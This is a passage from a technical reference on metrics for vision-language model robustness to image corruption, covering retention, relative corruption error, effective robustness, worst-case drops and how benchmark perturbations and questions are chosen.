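Damping avoids the instability of dividing by a small $C - g$, but it cannot replace subtracting chance. A model that goes from 50% to 25% on four-option questions has lost all its accuracy above chance. Its chance-corrected retention is 0, but its damped score is 0.50, the same as its plain retention. The choice between them matters less with hundreds of labels, where chance is close to zero, but with multiple choice it can change the order of models. On Bench-C with $g$ = 0.20, subtraction puts Qwen2.5-VL ahead of Emu3-Chat, 0.75 to 0.73, while damping puts Emu3-Chat ahead, 0.88 to 0.83.

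A low damped score also doesn't show that a model is fragile, because its clean accuracy may be too low to tell. ALBEF would have scored only about 6% even if it had kept its full 2.7% clean accuracy on the tiny images. Pathak and colleagues then average the damped scores, with a separate weight for each dataset.

### Measuring the floor by removing the image

Random guessing is often too low a baseline, because models can use clues in the question and its options to find the answer. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every model without the image. MMMU-Pro, a test of professional-level questions, has ten options per question, so chance accuracy is 10%, but their nine main models average 24% on it without the image. On MMBench, they average about 41%.

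With $N$ for this *no-image accuracy*, Saxena and colleagues define two measures. *Visual gain* is what the image adds, and *relative corruption error* (RCE) is the share of that gain that a perturbation removes:

$$\mathrm{VG} = C - N, \qquad \mathrm{RCE} = \frac{C - P}{C - N} \times 100\%$$

An RCE of 100% means that the model does no better than without an image. One minus RCE is $(P-N)/(C-N)$, so this is chance-corrected retention with $N$ in place of $g$. Here are three of the models, averaged over all 133 perturbation settings (the mean drop follows from the other figures):

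| Model and test | C | N | Visual gain | Mean drop | Mean RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, MMBench | 85.3 | 41.2 | 44.1 | 2.8 | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMMU-Pro | 33.0 | 22.2 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, MMBench | 88.4 | 40.2 | 48.2 | 1.9 | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, MMMU-Pro | 31.5 | 24.4 | 7.1 | −0.5 | −6.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B, MMMU-Pro | 42.0 | 26.9 | 15.1 | 0.8 | 5.2% |

Gemma loses almost the same number of points on both tests, but its RCE is nearly four times as high on MMMU-Pro. The 2.6 points it loses there are a small part of its total score but a quarter of what the images contribute, which is the loss RCE is designed to measure.

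Ranking models by RCE is harder to defend. Qwen3-VL-4B ranks first on MMMU-Pro and InternVL3.5-14B fifth, although InternVL3.5-14B gets about 41% right on perturbed images and Qwen3-VL-4B only 32%. The two models with the best RCE on this test also have the smallest visual gains, so they had little accuracy to lose when the images were perturbed.

RCE can also give a worse score to a model with more general knowledge. Suppose two models both drop from 80% accuracy on clean images to 72% on perturbed ones, but without images one gets 40% right and the other 60%. Their RCEs are 20% and 40%, even though they are equally accurate on both sets of images. If the second model gets its extra answers from general knowledge, a user has no reason to prefer the first.

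### When the visual gain is small

Saxena and colleagues note that every visual gain in their data is above 7 points, so dividing by the gain is always well-defined, but the result can be imprecise. They give their MMMU-Pro sample as 532 questions, though the percentages they report fit 324 better. The standard error of Qwen3-VL-4B's clean accuracy is 2.0 points with 532 questions and 2.6 with 324. The standard error of its visual gain could be as large as 2.7 or 3.5 points, respectively, if right answers with and without the image were unrelated. It is probably somewhat smaller, because questions that are easy with the image tend to be easy without it, but it is still large for a denominator of 7.1 points.

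Clean accuracy makes this worse because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If Qwen3-VL-4B had scored one point higher on the clean images, a difference of three to five questions, its mean drop would be 0.5 points instead of −0.5 and its visual gain would be 8.1 points. Its RCE would be 6.4% instead of −6.8%. The same change on MMBench would raise its RCE only from 3.9% to 5.9%.

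Saxena and colleagues take the negative value as confirmation that Qwen3-VL-4B makes minimal use of images on this test. The small visual gain suggests this, but the minus sign adds almost no further evidence. The model's RCE also exceeds 100% under strong upsampling and strong elastic distortion, which adds similarly little. In each setting, the model loses 7.4 points against a visual gain of 7.1, so it answers one or two fewer questions correctly than it does without an image. Saxena and colleagues call these settings "truly adversarial", although nobody searched for them to make the model fail.

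Anyone who reports RCE should also report the visual gain and an interval, which can be estimated by recomputing the score on many random resamples of the questions. If the interval for the visual gain includes zero, the ratio isn't worth reporting.

### Driving questions without a view of the road

In some tests the visual gain disappears altogether. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built DriveBench, which tests 12 VLMs on driving scenes with clean images, 15 corruptions and no usable image at all. For the last condition, the models got completely black pictures. Xie and colleagues report these accuracies on multiple-choice questions about how another object is moving and about what the car carrying the camera will do:

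| Model | Other object: clean | Black | Own car: clean | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

Three of the seven models have a visual gain of zero or less on the questions about other objects, and four do on the questions about the car itself, so RCE is useless in those cases. All the accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. People got 93.3% and 69.5% right on the clean images, so the images contain the information needed to answer.

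Xie and colleagues trace much of this to the questions. A typical one asks about the object at certain pixel coordinates in a certain camera's view, and a vehicle near the middle of the front camera's view is probably going straight ahead. LLaVA-1.5 answers "Going Ahead" whatever the picture shows. It still scores 50%, so that must be the right answer to about half of the questions, and always giving it works far better than choosing randomly among three options. The imbalance was worse in the dataset from which DriveBench took its questions, where 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement were to go straight. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers better.

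GPT-4o scores 59.0% on both the clean and the black images, so subtracting its black-image accuracy leaves nothing. Subtracting chance accuracy instead, with three options per question, would leave almost 26 points that could be mistaken for visual ability. The equal scores don't prove that GPT-4o ignored the clean pictures, since it may have got different questions right, but its accuracy can't show how well it sees the road.

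Accuracy on a black image isn't a perfect baseline either. Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B score well below one in three on the questions about other objects. They may have declined to answer, as some models did when the question mentioned that the image was corrupted. Declining is sensible when there is nothing to see, but it counts as wrong, which lowers $N$ and makes the visual gain look larger than it would if the model had guessed.

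Graded answers have the same weakness. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, GPT-4o scores 35.4 on perception questions with clean images, 35.3 with corrupted ones and 36.5 with black ones. Human drivers, who answered only the multiple-choice part, scored 47.7 with clean images and 38.3 with corrupted ones. A ranking by retention would put GPT-4o, at almost 1.00, far ahead of the human drivers, at 0.80.

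## Robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Retention adjusts for a model's general ability by dividing by clean accuracy, but it still tends to favour weak models. *Effective robustness* is instead how far a model's accuracy on perturbed images is above what is usual for models with the same clean accuracy.

Taori and colleagues proposed the measure in 2020 for classifiers trained on ImageNet. They focused mainly on *natural distribution shifts*, where the second test set contains unmodified images from a different source. One such set is ImageNetV2, which researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The calculation is the same for perturbed images.

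### Height above the curve

The tester first plots the clean accuracy $x$ and the shifted accuracy of many ordinary models and fits a curve $\beta(x)$ through them. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = P(f) - \beta(C(f)), \qquad \mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = a\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b$$

Here $\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. A straight line can't describe accuracies over their whole range, because accuracy can't go below 0 or above 1. The logit scale stretches both ends, so going from 90% to 95% counts for almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%.

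For example, an ordinary least-squares fit on the logit scale to ten of the VLMs in the Bench-C tables above gives $a$ = 0.759 and $b$ = −0.266, with $R^2$ = 0.97. SAIL-VL-1.6 has C = 0.58, so logit(C) is 0.323. The predicted logit of P is 0.759 × 0.323 − 0.266 = −0.021, which corresponds to an accuracy of 49.5%. The model's actual accuracy is 51.7%, so its effective robustness is +2.2 points.

| Model | C | P | Predicted P | Effective robustness |
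|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0 | 51.7 | 49.5 | +2.2 |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1 | 40.1 | 39.0 | +1.1 |
| Kimi-VL | 63.0 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7 | 55.2 | 56.5 | −1.3 |
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2 | 31.1 | 32.5 | −1.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL scores 24 points higher than Emu3-Chat on corrupted images, but the two have practically the same effective robustness. A weighted average of C and P would put them far apart because it rewards clean accuracy, whereas effective robustness subtracts the P that clean accuracy predicts. If a model with a clean accuracy of about 60% gains one point on clean images and none on corrupted ones, any weighted average that gives C some weight goes up, but the model's effective robustness falls by about 0.8 points because the curve predicts a higher P.

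This is intentional. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another's falls from 90% to 76%. They want to call the first model more robust, even though the second is more accurate on both test sets. That is a reasonable use of the word, but anyone choosing between the two on accuracy should pick the second.

### Why a second measure is necessary

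Making a model less accurate can easily raise its effective robustness. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL answered half of the Bench-C questions by guessing among four options. Its clean accuracy would fall to about 45.9% and its perturbed accuracy to 40.1%, but its effective robustness would rise from −1.3 to −0.2. Corrupting the images doesn't make random guesses less accurate, so mixing them in moves the model closer to the line P = C.

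Among real models, too, a less accurate model can have higher effective robustness than a more accurate one. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on blurred images that gets only 31.9% right on ImageNet, while a comparable ResNet-50 with ordinary training gets 76.1%. The blur-trained model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is +1.3 points, compared with +1.1 for the most accurate model they tested, which gets 88.3% right on ImageNet.

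They therefore paired it with their version of relative robustness, the gain of a modified model $f'$ over the original $f$ on shifted images:

$$\tau(f') = P(f') - P(f)$$

They consider a method useful only if its effective robustness and relative robustness are both positive, and the two can differ widely. ImageNet-Vid-Robust is a video test that counts a model as correct only if it classifies every frame in a group of similar neighbouring frames correctly. On this test, ResNet-50 models trained to resist adversarial perturbations have an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5. They lose less accuracy than their clean accuracy would suggest, but the ordinary ResNet-50 is still more accurate on the difficult frames.

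Relative robustness helps judge a training method or a way of prompting. In Xu and colleagues' results, for example, visual chain of thought has a $\tau$ of +8.0 points over direct answering. Relative robustness doesn't help compare two unrelated VLMs, because neither is a modified version of the other. The obvious substitute is to report P itself next to effective robustness.

*MULTIBENCH* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) defines both terms differently again. The benchmark covers models that combine inputs such as text, audio and sensor readings, any of which may be noisy or missing. Its relative robustness is accuracy on the imperfect data, so it resembles P rather than $\tau$. Its effective robustness is the rate at which accuracy falls, adjusted for differences in clean accuracy, so it is not comparable with a height above a fitted curve.

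### How regular the trend is

Effective robustness makes sense only if clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 trained models and found that it often does, to a surprising degree. These are some of their fits, for models trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small object photos), ImageNet and satellite images:

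| Clean test | Shifted test | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same images with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same images with changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |

Old methods such as nearest neighbours lie on the same line as modern networks. Training a network for longer, or on more images of the same kind, moves it along the line but not above it.

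A simple model shows where such a line could come from. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a straight boundary separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves their centres a little in a random direction. Miller and colleagues prove that, for any boundary chosen without knowledge of that direction,

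$$\Phi^{-1}(P) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(C),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, a close relative of the logit. The approximation gets better as the number of dimensions grows. The line can break if someone picks the direction to hurt the tested models, as in an adversarial search, or if a model's earlier training contained information about the shift.

The correlation between clean and perturbed accuracy can also break down if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, which may explain the oddest exception in the data. Adding plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images gives an $R^2$ of only 0.44, but $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

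Medical images gave another exception. On tissue samples from a hospital not in the training data, models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data together with irrelevant features can even make clean and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. So a tester has to check the fit for each kind of shift before using the measure.

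### CLIP and the choice of clean test

For several years before OpenAI released CLIP, almost nothing made image classifiers much more accurate under natural shifts than their clean accuracy predicted. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that the model closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12 points, while CLIP lost about 6.

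CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, so it was unclear which difference had made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained CLIP-style models on them. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same images, so learning from text alone did not explain CLIP's robustness.

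They then did the reverse with YFCC, a large and more varied collection of Flickr photos. They trained a network on the images alone, then taught it class labels found by simple word matching in the captions. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions, and its effective robustness was similar. They concluded that the varied training images were the main cause of the robustness. They also tried over a hundred ways of wording CLIP's labels. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, just as mixing in random guesses would.

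Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, questioned whether there was any extra robustness to explain. ImageNet accuracy is a fair measure of clean accuracy for a model trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on different data. They built a second clean test from YFCC images and compared models trained on each dataset, with ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When ImageNet was the clean test, most YFCC models were above the line for ImageNet models, and the reverse was true when YFCC was the clean test. A model looks more robust when the clean test is less like its training data, because its lower clean accuracy lowers the shifted accuracy that the line predicts.

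Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean tests, which replaces the line with a plane:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = a_1\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + a_2\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

Average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero for the CLIP models that the researchers trained on LAION, a set of image-text pairs from the web, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for those they trained on YFCC. The plane also fitted much better. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, $R^2$ rose from 0.216 to 0.982 in the comparison with LAION. But some larger LAION models that the researchers downloaded were still 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R.

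Both papers trace CLIP's advantage to its training data, but they differ on whether to call the result robustness. Someone who needs a model to recognise drawings can still benefit from CLIP's higher accuracy on them. Shi and colleagues' result matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether CLIP's training method adds anything beyond the data.

### Fitting a trend for today's VLMs

Published fits of this kind seem to be rare for VLMs that generate text, even in 2025 and 2026. Saxena and colleagues, for example, rely on drops. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which ranks VLMs by the cues they rely on, cites earlier work on related trends. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions MMRobust-Bench, a benchmark with 14 corruptions on which robustness correlated only weakly with accuracy. If robustness there means a drop or a ratio, C and P could still be closely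 related.

The clean test is one obstacle, because the plane requires a test set for each training distribution, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge is impossible for models with private training data. A model trained on images much like those in the benchmark could therefore get a lower effective robustness than one that was not, and outsiders couldn't tell why. Corrupted images also may not be a distribution shift for a VLM. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds VLMs fairly robust to many common corruptions and suggests that their training data already contains many such images.

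Fine-tuning all models on the same data helps to some extent. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) does this for questions about images, using one shared dataset as the clean test and others with altered images, questions or answers as shifted tests. But the models' earlier training still differs, which can matter. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, fine-tuned models stayed on the usual line for satellite images but formed a different one for wildlife photos.

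The small number of models is another problem. Taori and colleagues fitted their curve through 78 classifiers with standard training and left out those designed to be robust. VLM benchmarks often test between 10 and 20 models, and outsiders usually can't tell which developers trained on corrupted images. With so few points, one model can move the curve noticeably. Leaving Emu3-Chat out of the Bench-C fit changes Falcon2's effective robustness from +1.1 to −0.1 and Qwen2.5-VL's from −1.3 to −0.6. These changes are as large as most of the differences the measure is supposed to detect.

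Finally, the very close fits come mostly from natural shifts, and accuracy under corruption follows clean accuracy less closely. In Taori and colleagues' data, the standard classifiers FixResNet50 and DPN-98 have clean accuracies of 79.0% and 79.2%. Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 differs by less than one point, but their average accuracies under corruption are 43.3% and 51.8%. Across the models without standard training, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and to ImageNetV2 is only 0.24. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP's advantage over standard models was largely limited to natural shifts. A curve for corruptions has to be fitted to corruption results, preferably separately for each type, since fog and noise behaved so differently on CIFAR-10.

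Effective robustness is probably most useful inside a company that trains VLMs. The company knows its own training data and has many versions of each model saved during training, which could provide enough points for a curve. If a new training method puts a model clearly above that curve and also raises P, the company has good evidence that the method improves robustness to the tested corruptions. For a public ranking of unrelated VLMs, the curve is currently too uncertain, and a model's position relative to it is a poor guide to how many questions the model gets right.

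## Averages, worst cases and the choice of perturbations

Perturbed accuracy P is already a weighted score before anyone combines it with clean accuracy C. It is one case of

$$P_v = \sum_{k,s} v_{k,s}\,A_{k,s}, \qquad \sum_{k,s} v_{k,s} = 1,$$

where $v_{k,s}$ is the weight on $A_{k,s}$, the accuracy under one condition. The plain mean gives every condition in the test the same weight, and every condition that the tester left out gets a weight of zero.

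Weighting every condition equally doesn't necessarily weight every kind of damage equally. In VLM-RobustBench, the benchmark of Saxena and colleagues, ten of the 49 perturbation types change aspects of colour or tone such as brightness, contrast and saturation. At three severities each, they make up 30 of the 133 settings, or 23% of an average over settings. JPEG compression makes up three settings, or 2%. The weight given to colour depends on how many kinds of colour change the benchmark includes, not on how often colour problems occur.

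### Mean, minimum and failure rate

The two invented models at the start of this reference tie at C = 80 and P = 73, although Model B falls to 68% under middling blur and 30% under heavy blur. Other summaries separate them:

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy (P) | 73 | 73 |
| Lowest accuracy | 60 | 30 |
| Worst-case retention | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Conditions with a drop above 8 points | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
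| Conditions with a drop above 20 points | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

*Worst-case retention* is the lowest accuracy under any single condition divided by clean accuracy, $\min_{k,s} A_{k,s}/C$. It reflects only one condition, which may differ between models. A *failure rate* is the share of conditions in which the drop exceeds a threshold. It ignores how far a drop goes past the threshold, so Model B's loss of 50 points counts the same as its loss of 12. Changing the threshold can also reverse the models' ranking, as the last two rows show.

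The mean suits a user who receives a mixture of images and for whom all errors are about equally serious. The minimum is more useful if one bad condition could last, as when a camera on a vehicle stays out of focus for a whole shift. The user can probably ignore the minimum if the condition that produces it never occurs in their work.

### One setting decides the worst case

At ICML 2026, Saxena and colleagues presented VLM-RobustBench results for 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Mild glass blur, which imitates a view through textured glass, lowers accuracy on MMBench by about 8 points on average, and the most harmful settings lower it by up to 34 points. An earlier version of the paper covers 11 models in more detail, and the figures below are for its nine main models.

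Over all 133 settings, the mean drop on MMBench is only about 2.5 points. The worst setting for every model is strong upsampling, which enlarges the image sixfold by interpolation and costs 30.7 points on average. Here are three of the models (the mean drop follows from the other published figures):

| Model | C | Mean drop | Worst drop | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 1.9 | 26.3 | 5 of 133 |
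| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 2.1 | 33.9 | 6 of 133 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 13 of 133 |

A severe failure is a drop of more than a tenth of the model's clean accuracy. Molmo2-8B has the third-smallest mean drop of the nine models but the largest worst drop. InternVL3.5-4B has the largest mean drop and the highest number of severe failures, but its worst drop ranks in the middle. On MMBench, all nine models have their worst drop under strong upsampling, so ranking them by worst drop ignores the other 132 settings. That ranking would be a poor basis for choosing a model unless the user plans to enlarge images.

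Upsampling also has a large effect on the mean drop. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the three severities of upsampling and the two higher severities of elastic distortion are only five of the 133 settings, but they account for almost 30% of the total loss. The mean drop would have been much smaller on a benchmark without those two perturbation types.

Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is how most VLMs process images. The vision encoder splits an image into small patches, and warping or resampling disturbs the pattern inside each patch, whereas darkening or compression mostly preserves it. They did not test this hypothesis.

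Some of the other large drops may occur simply because the perturbation changes the correct answer. Inverting the colours lowers MMBench scores by 10.1 points, but it also changes the correct answer to any question about colour, much as a flip swaps left and right. The question category with the largest average loss is image style, which a perturbation could easily alter. An average that includes such cases counts some right answers as errors.

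Another problem with the severe-failure rate is that its threshold depends on clean accuracy. Gemma-3-12B has 36 severe failures on MMMU-Pro, the harder test, and 11 on MMBench, yet its worst drop is 9.9 points on MMMU-Pro and 32.1 on MMBench. Its clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro is 33.0%, so a loss of 3.4 points already counts as severe.

### When higher severity does less harm

Testers usually choose severity levels so that the image looks worse at each step. These are the average drops on MMBench for two model families, in points at low, middle and high severity:

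| Perturbation | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

Glass blur moves nearby pixels around at random and then smooths the result. It does the most harm at its lowest severity, possibly because more smoothing hides some of the jagged edges that lead the model to make errors. The only parameter Saxena and colleagues list for it is the width of the smoothing.

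When a perturbation does less harm at a higher severity, a plain mean over severities is still valid arithmetic, but it no longer describes a progression from mild to serious harm. Weighting by severity can be more misleading. Suppose a tester assumes that heavy damage is rare and weights the three levels 3:2:1, from mildest to most severe. For InternVL3.5, the average loss from upsampling falls from 17.3 to 12.9 points, as intended, but the loss from glass blur rises from 8.4 to 8.9. A tester who saves time by running only the highest severity, expecting it to do the most harm, would find a glass blur loss of under 6 points across the nine models, although the loss from mild glass blur is 8 points.

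Saxena and colleagues count a violation whenever a model loses more at one severity than at the next. This happens for 30% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that the violations reflect true model behaviour rather than sampling variance, because the perturbations use fixed random seeds. Fixed seeds make a rerun give the same result, but a different sample of questions could still change it. Many corruptions barely affect accuracy, so one or two questions can reverse the order of two severities. If the order were random, 83% of the combinations would show a violation, so the MMMU-Pro figure probably includes a lot of noise. The glass blur result is more convincing because it appears in both families above and on both tests.

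Accuracy can even rise when image quality falls. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied controlled degradations to several benchmarks and found such gains for whole models and tasks, as well as for individual questions.

### Why the largest of 133 drops is too large

Each measured drop is the true drop plus an error that depends on which questions happen to be in the test. The mean over 133 settings cancels part of that error. The maximum does the opposite, because it tends to pick a setting whose error made the drop look larger. For true drops $D_j$ and measured drops $\hat{D}_j$ with errors that average zero,

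$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j \hat{D}_j\right] \ge \max_j D_j.$$

The size of the errors follows from how often answers change. If a share $h$ of the $N$ questions goes from right to wrong under a perturbation and a share $b$ goes from wrong to right, the standard error of the drop is

$$\sqrt{\frac{h + b - (h-b)^2}{N}}.$$

At low severity on MMMU-Pro, Saxena and colleagues report averages of $h$ = 2.2% and $b$ = 1.7%, which give a standard error of about one point. The largest of 133 independent errors is on average about 2.6 standard errors above zero, so a model that no perturbation truly harms could still show a worst drop of two or three points. The real figure is probably somewhat lower because all 133 drops use the same questions and the same clean result, so their errors are not independent.

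This bias is small on MMBench compared with a loss of 30 points. It matters more on MMMU-Pro, where the worst drops range from 5.6 to 14.5 points. InternVL3.5-14B loses 9.6 points under strong zoom blur and 9.3 under both strong elastic distortion and strong upsampling. The difference is one or two questions, so chance largely determines which perturbation counts as the worst case.

The bias also grows with the number of conditions. With 15 conditions instead of 133, the largest error averages about 1.7 standard errors, so worst-case figures aren't comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of conditions. A benchmark with more conditions is also more likely to include one that really does severely reduce accuracy. To remove most of the bias, a tester can use half of the questions to find the worst condition and the other half to measure the drop under it, then repeat this over many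 random splits.

### Choosing five perturbations from eighteen

Running 133 settings is expensive, so many benchmarks use a shorter list. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested systematically which perturbations to keep. Their benchmark, OCR-Robust, has 812 questions that require a model to read text in an image and reason about it, for example on receipts, charts and tables. (OCR stands for optical character recognition.)

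For the selection, they tried 18 perturbations at four severities on six VLMs, with 100 questions from another dataset. They set the severities with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, so that each level meant about the same visible change for every perturbation. With $r_{m,c,s}$ as the retention of model $m$ under perturbation $c$ at severity $s$, and with $M$ models and $S$ severities, they computed three measures:

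$$\mathrm{Impact}_c = \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{m,s}\left(1 - r_{m,c,s}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{Separability}_c = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|r_{i,c,s} - r_{j,c,s}\right|$$

$$\mathrm{Monotonicity}_c = 1 - \frac{1}{M(S-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\mathbf{1}\left[r_{m,c,s+1} > r_{m,c,s}\right]$$

Impact is the average share of clean accuracy that the models lose. Separability is the average gap in retention between two models. Monotonicity is the share of steps up in severity at which retention does not rise. These are the results for some of the candidates, with the five chosen ones first:

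| Perturbation | Impact | Separability | Monotonicity | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic distortion | 0.310 | 0.211 | 0.889 | 98.4% |
| Snow | 0.217 | 0.211 | 0.778 | 85.8% |
| Glass blur | 0.445 | 0.258 | 0.667 | 85.6% |
| Motion blur | 0.292 | 0.313 | 0.611 | 72.2% |
| Colour shift | 0.230 | 0.112 | 0.833 | 44.2% |
| Defocus blur | 0.269 | 0.207 | 0.778 | 28.7% |
| Frost | 0.020 | 0.174 | 0.722 | 1.8% |
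| Pixelation | 0.461 | 0.295 | 0.722 | excluded |

Perturbations that changed the images by the same visible amount, as measured by LPIPS distance, reduced accuracy by very different amounts. The models lost 44.5% of their clean accuracy under glass blur and 2% under frost.

Pixelation had the highest impact and the second-highest separability, but Cheng and colleagues excluded it because it makes letters unrecognisable even at moderate severity. The principle is sound, since a question that nobody can answer from the image doesn't test robustness. The cutoff is less clear, because they kept glass blur, which had almost the same impact.

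They then picked the five perturbations greedily, one at a time, while also aiming for variety. They included colour shift mainly to cover colour damage. Defocus blur has a higher impact than colour shift and nearly twice the separability, but the set already had two kinds of blur. Choosing colour shift may have been a good decision, since it was later found to be one of the main causes of loss on charts and tables.

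Cheng and colleagues estimated the selection rates with a bootstrap. They drew 100 questions at random from the original 100, with repetition, and reran the selection, 1,000 times in all. Elastic distortion was among the five in 98.4% of the runs and colour shift in only 44.2%, so the exact set they used came up in at most 44.2% of them. Every run also used the same six models, and a different group might have favoured other perturbations. Some of the measured separability is probably noise, because frost barely lowers the models' scores on average but separates the models more than colour shift does. Cheng and colleagues present the set as a reasonable choice for their study and don't claim it is the best one.

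Choosing perturbations for their impact also lowers the final score. The six models keep 82% of their clean accuracy on average over all 18 perturbations, but only 70% over the chosen five. Differences in retention between OCR-Robust and a benchmark full of fog and contrast changes therefore partly reflect the choice of perturbations.

### Two perturbations at once

A photo of a receipt may be blurred, badly lit and compressed at once. P usually gives such combinations no weight, because most benchmarks apply one perturbation at a time. Cheng and colleagues ran a small pilot with GPT-5.1 on 482 of their questions, mostly about documents and text in photos. They combined five perturbations in pairs at medium severity and divided each pair's drop in score by the sum of the drops that its two perturbations caused separately. A ratio of 1 means that the two drops are additive.

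| Pair | Sum of separate drops | Drop together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation and snow | 6.6 | 12.7 | 1.91 |
| Elastic distortion and snow | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.47 |
| Colour shift and snow | 8.5 | 9.2 | 1.08 |
| Colour shift and elastic distortion | 4.6 | 3.5 | 0.77 |
| Elastic distortion and glass blur | 0 | 1.9 | undefined |

The ratio is above 1 for six of the nine pairs where it is defined, so results from single perturbations may underestimate the loss on photos with several problems, but the evidence is weak. Adding glass blur to colour shift and snow reduced the loss from 9.2 to 7.9 points, probably by chance, since the difference is only about six questions.

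The pilot also raises doubts about the selection of perturbations. Two of those chosen, glass blur and elastic distortion, did not lower GPT-5.1's score when applied on their own at this severity. Pixelation, which Cheng and colleagues had excluded as too destructive, lowered it by only about 2.7 points. The questions and severity settings differ from those in the selection study, but a perturbation that makes text unreadable in one set of images evidently doesn't always do so in another.

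### Choosing the questions

A tester can also select questions, and this changes the weights in the same way, because every discarded question gets a weight of zero. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) describe their method in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, the first version of their paper on Bench-C. They gave the 4,000 candidate questions to three small models (MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B) and measured, for each question and corruption type, how much a model's answer varied across the five severities:

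$$G = \frac{1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2}{1 - 1/K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ is the share of severities at which the model chose option $k$. $G$ is 0 if the answer never changes. If a model picks A three times and B twice on a question with four options, $G$ is 0.64. They averaged $G$ over models and corruptions, added a term that favours questions unlike those already selected, and kept the 849 questions that scored above the mean.

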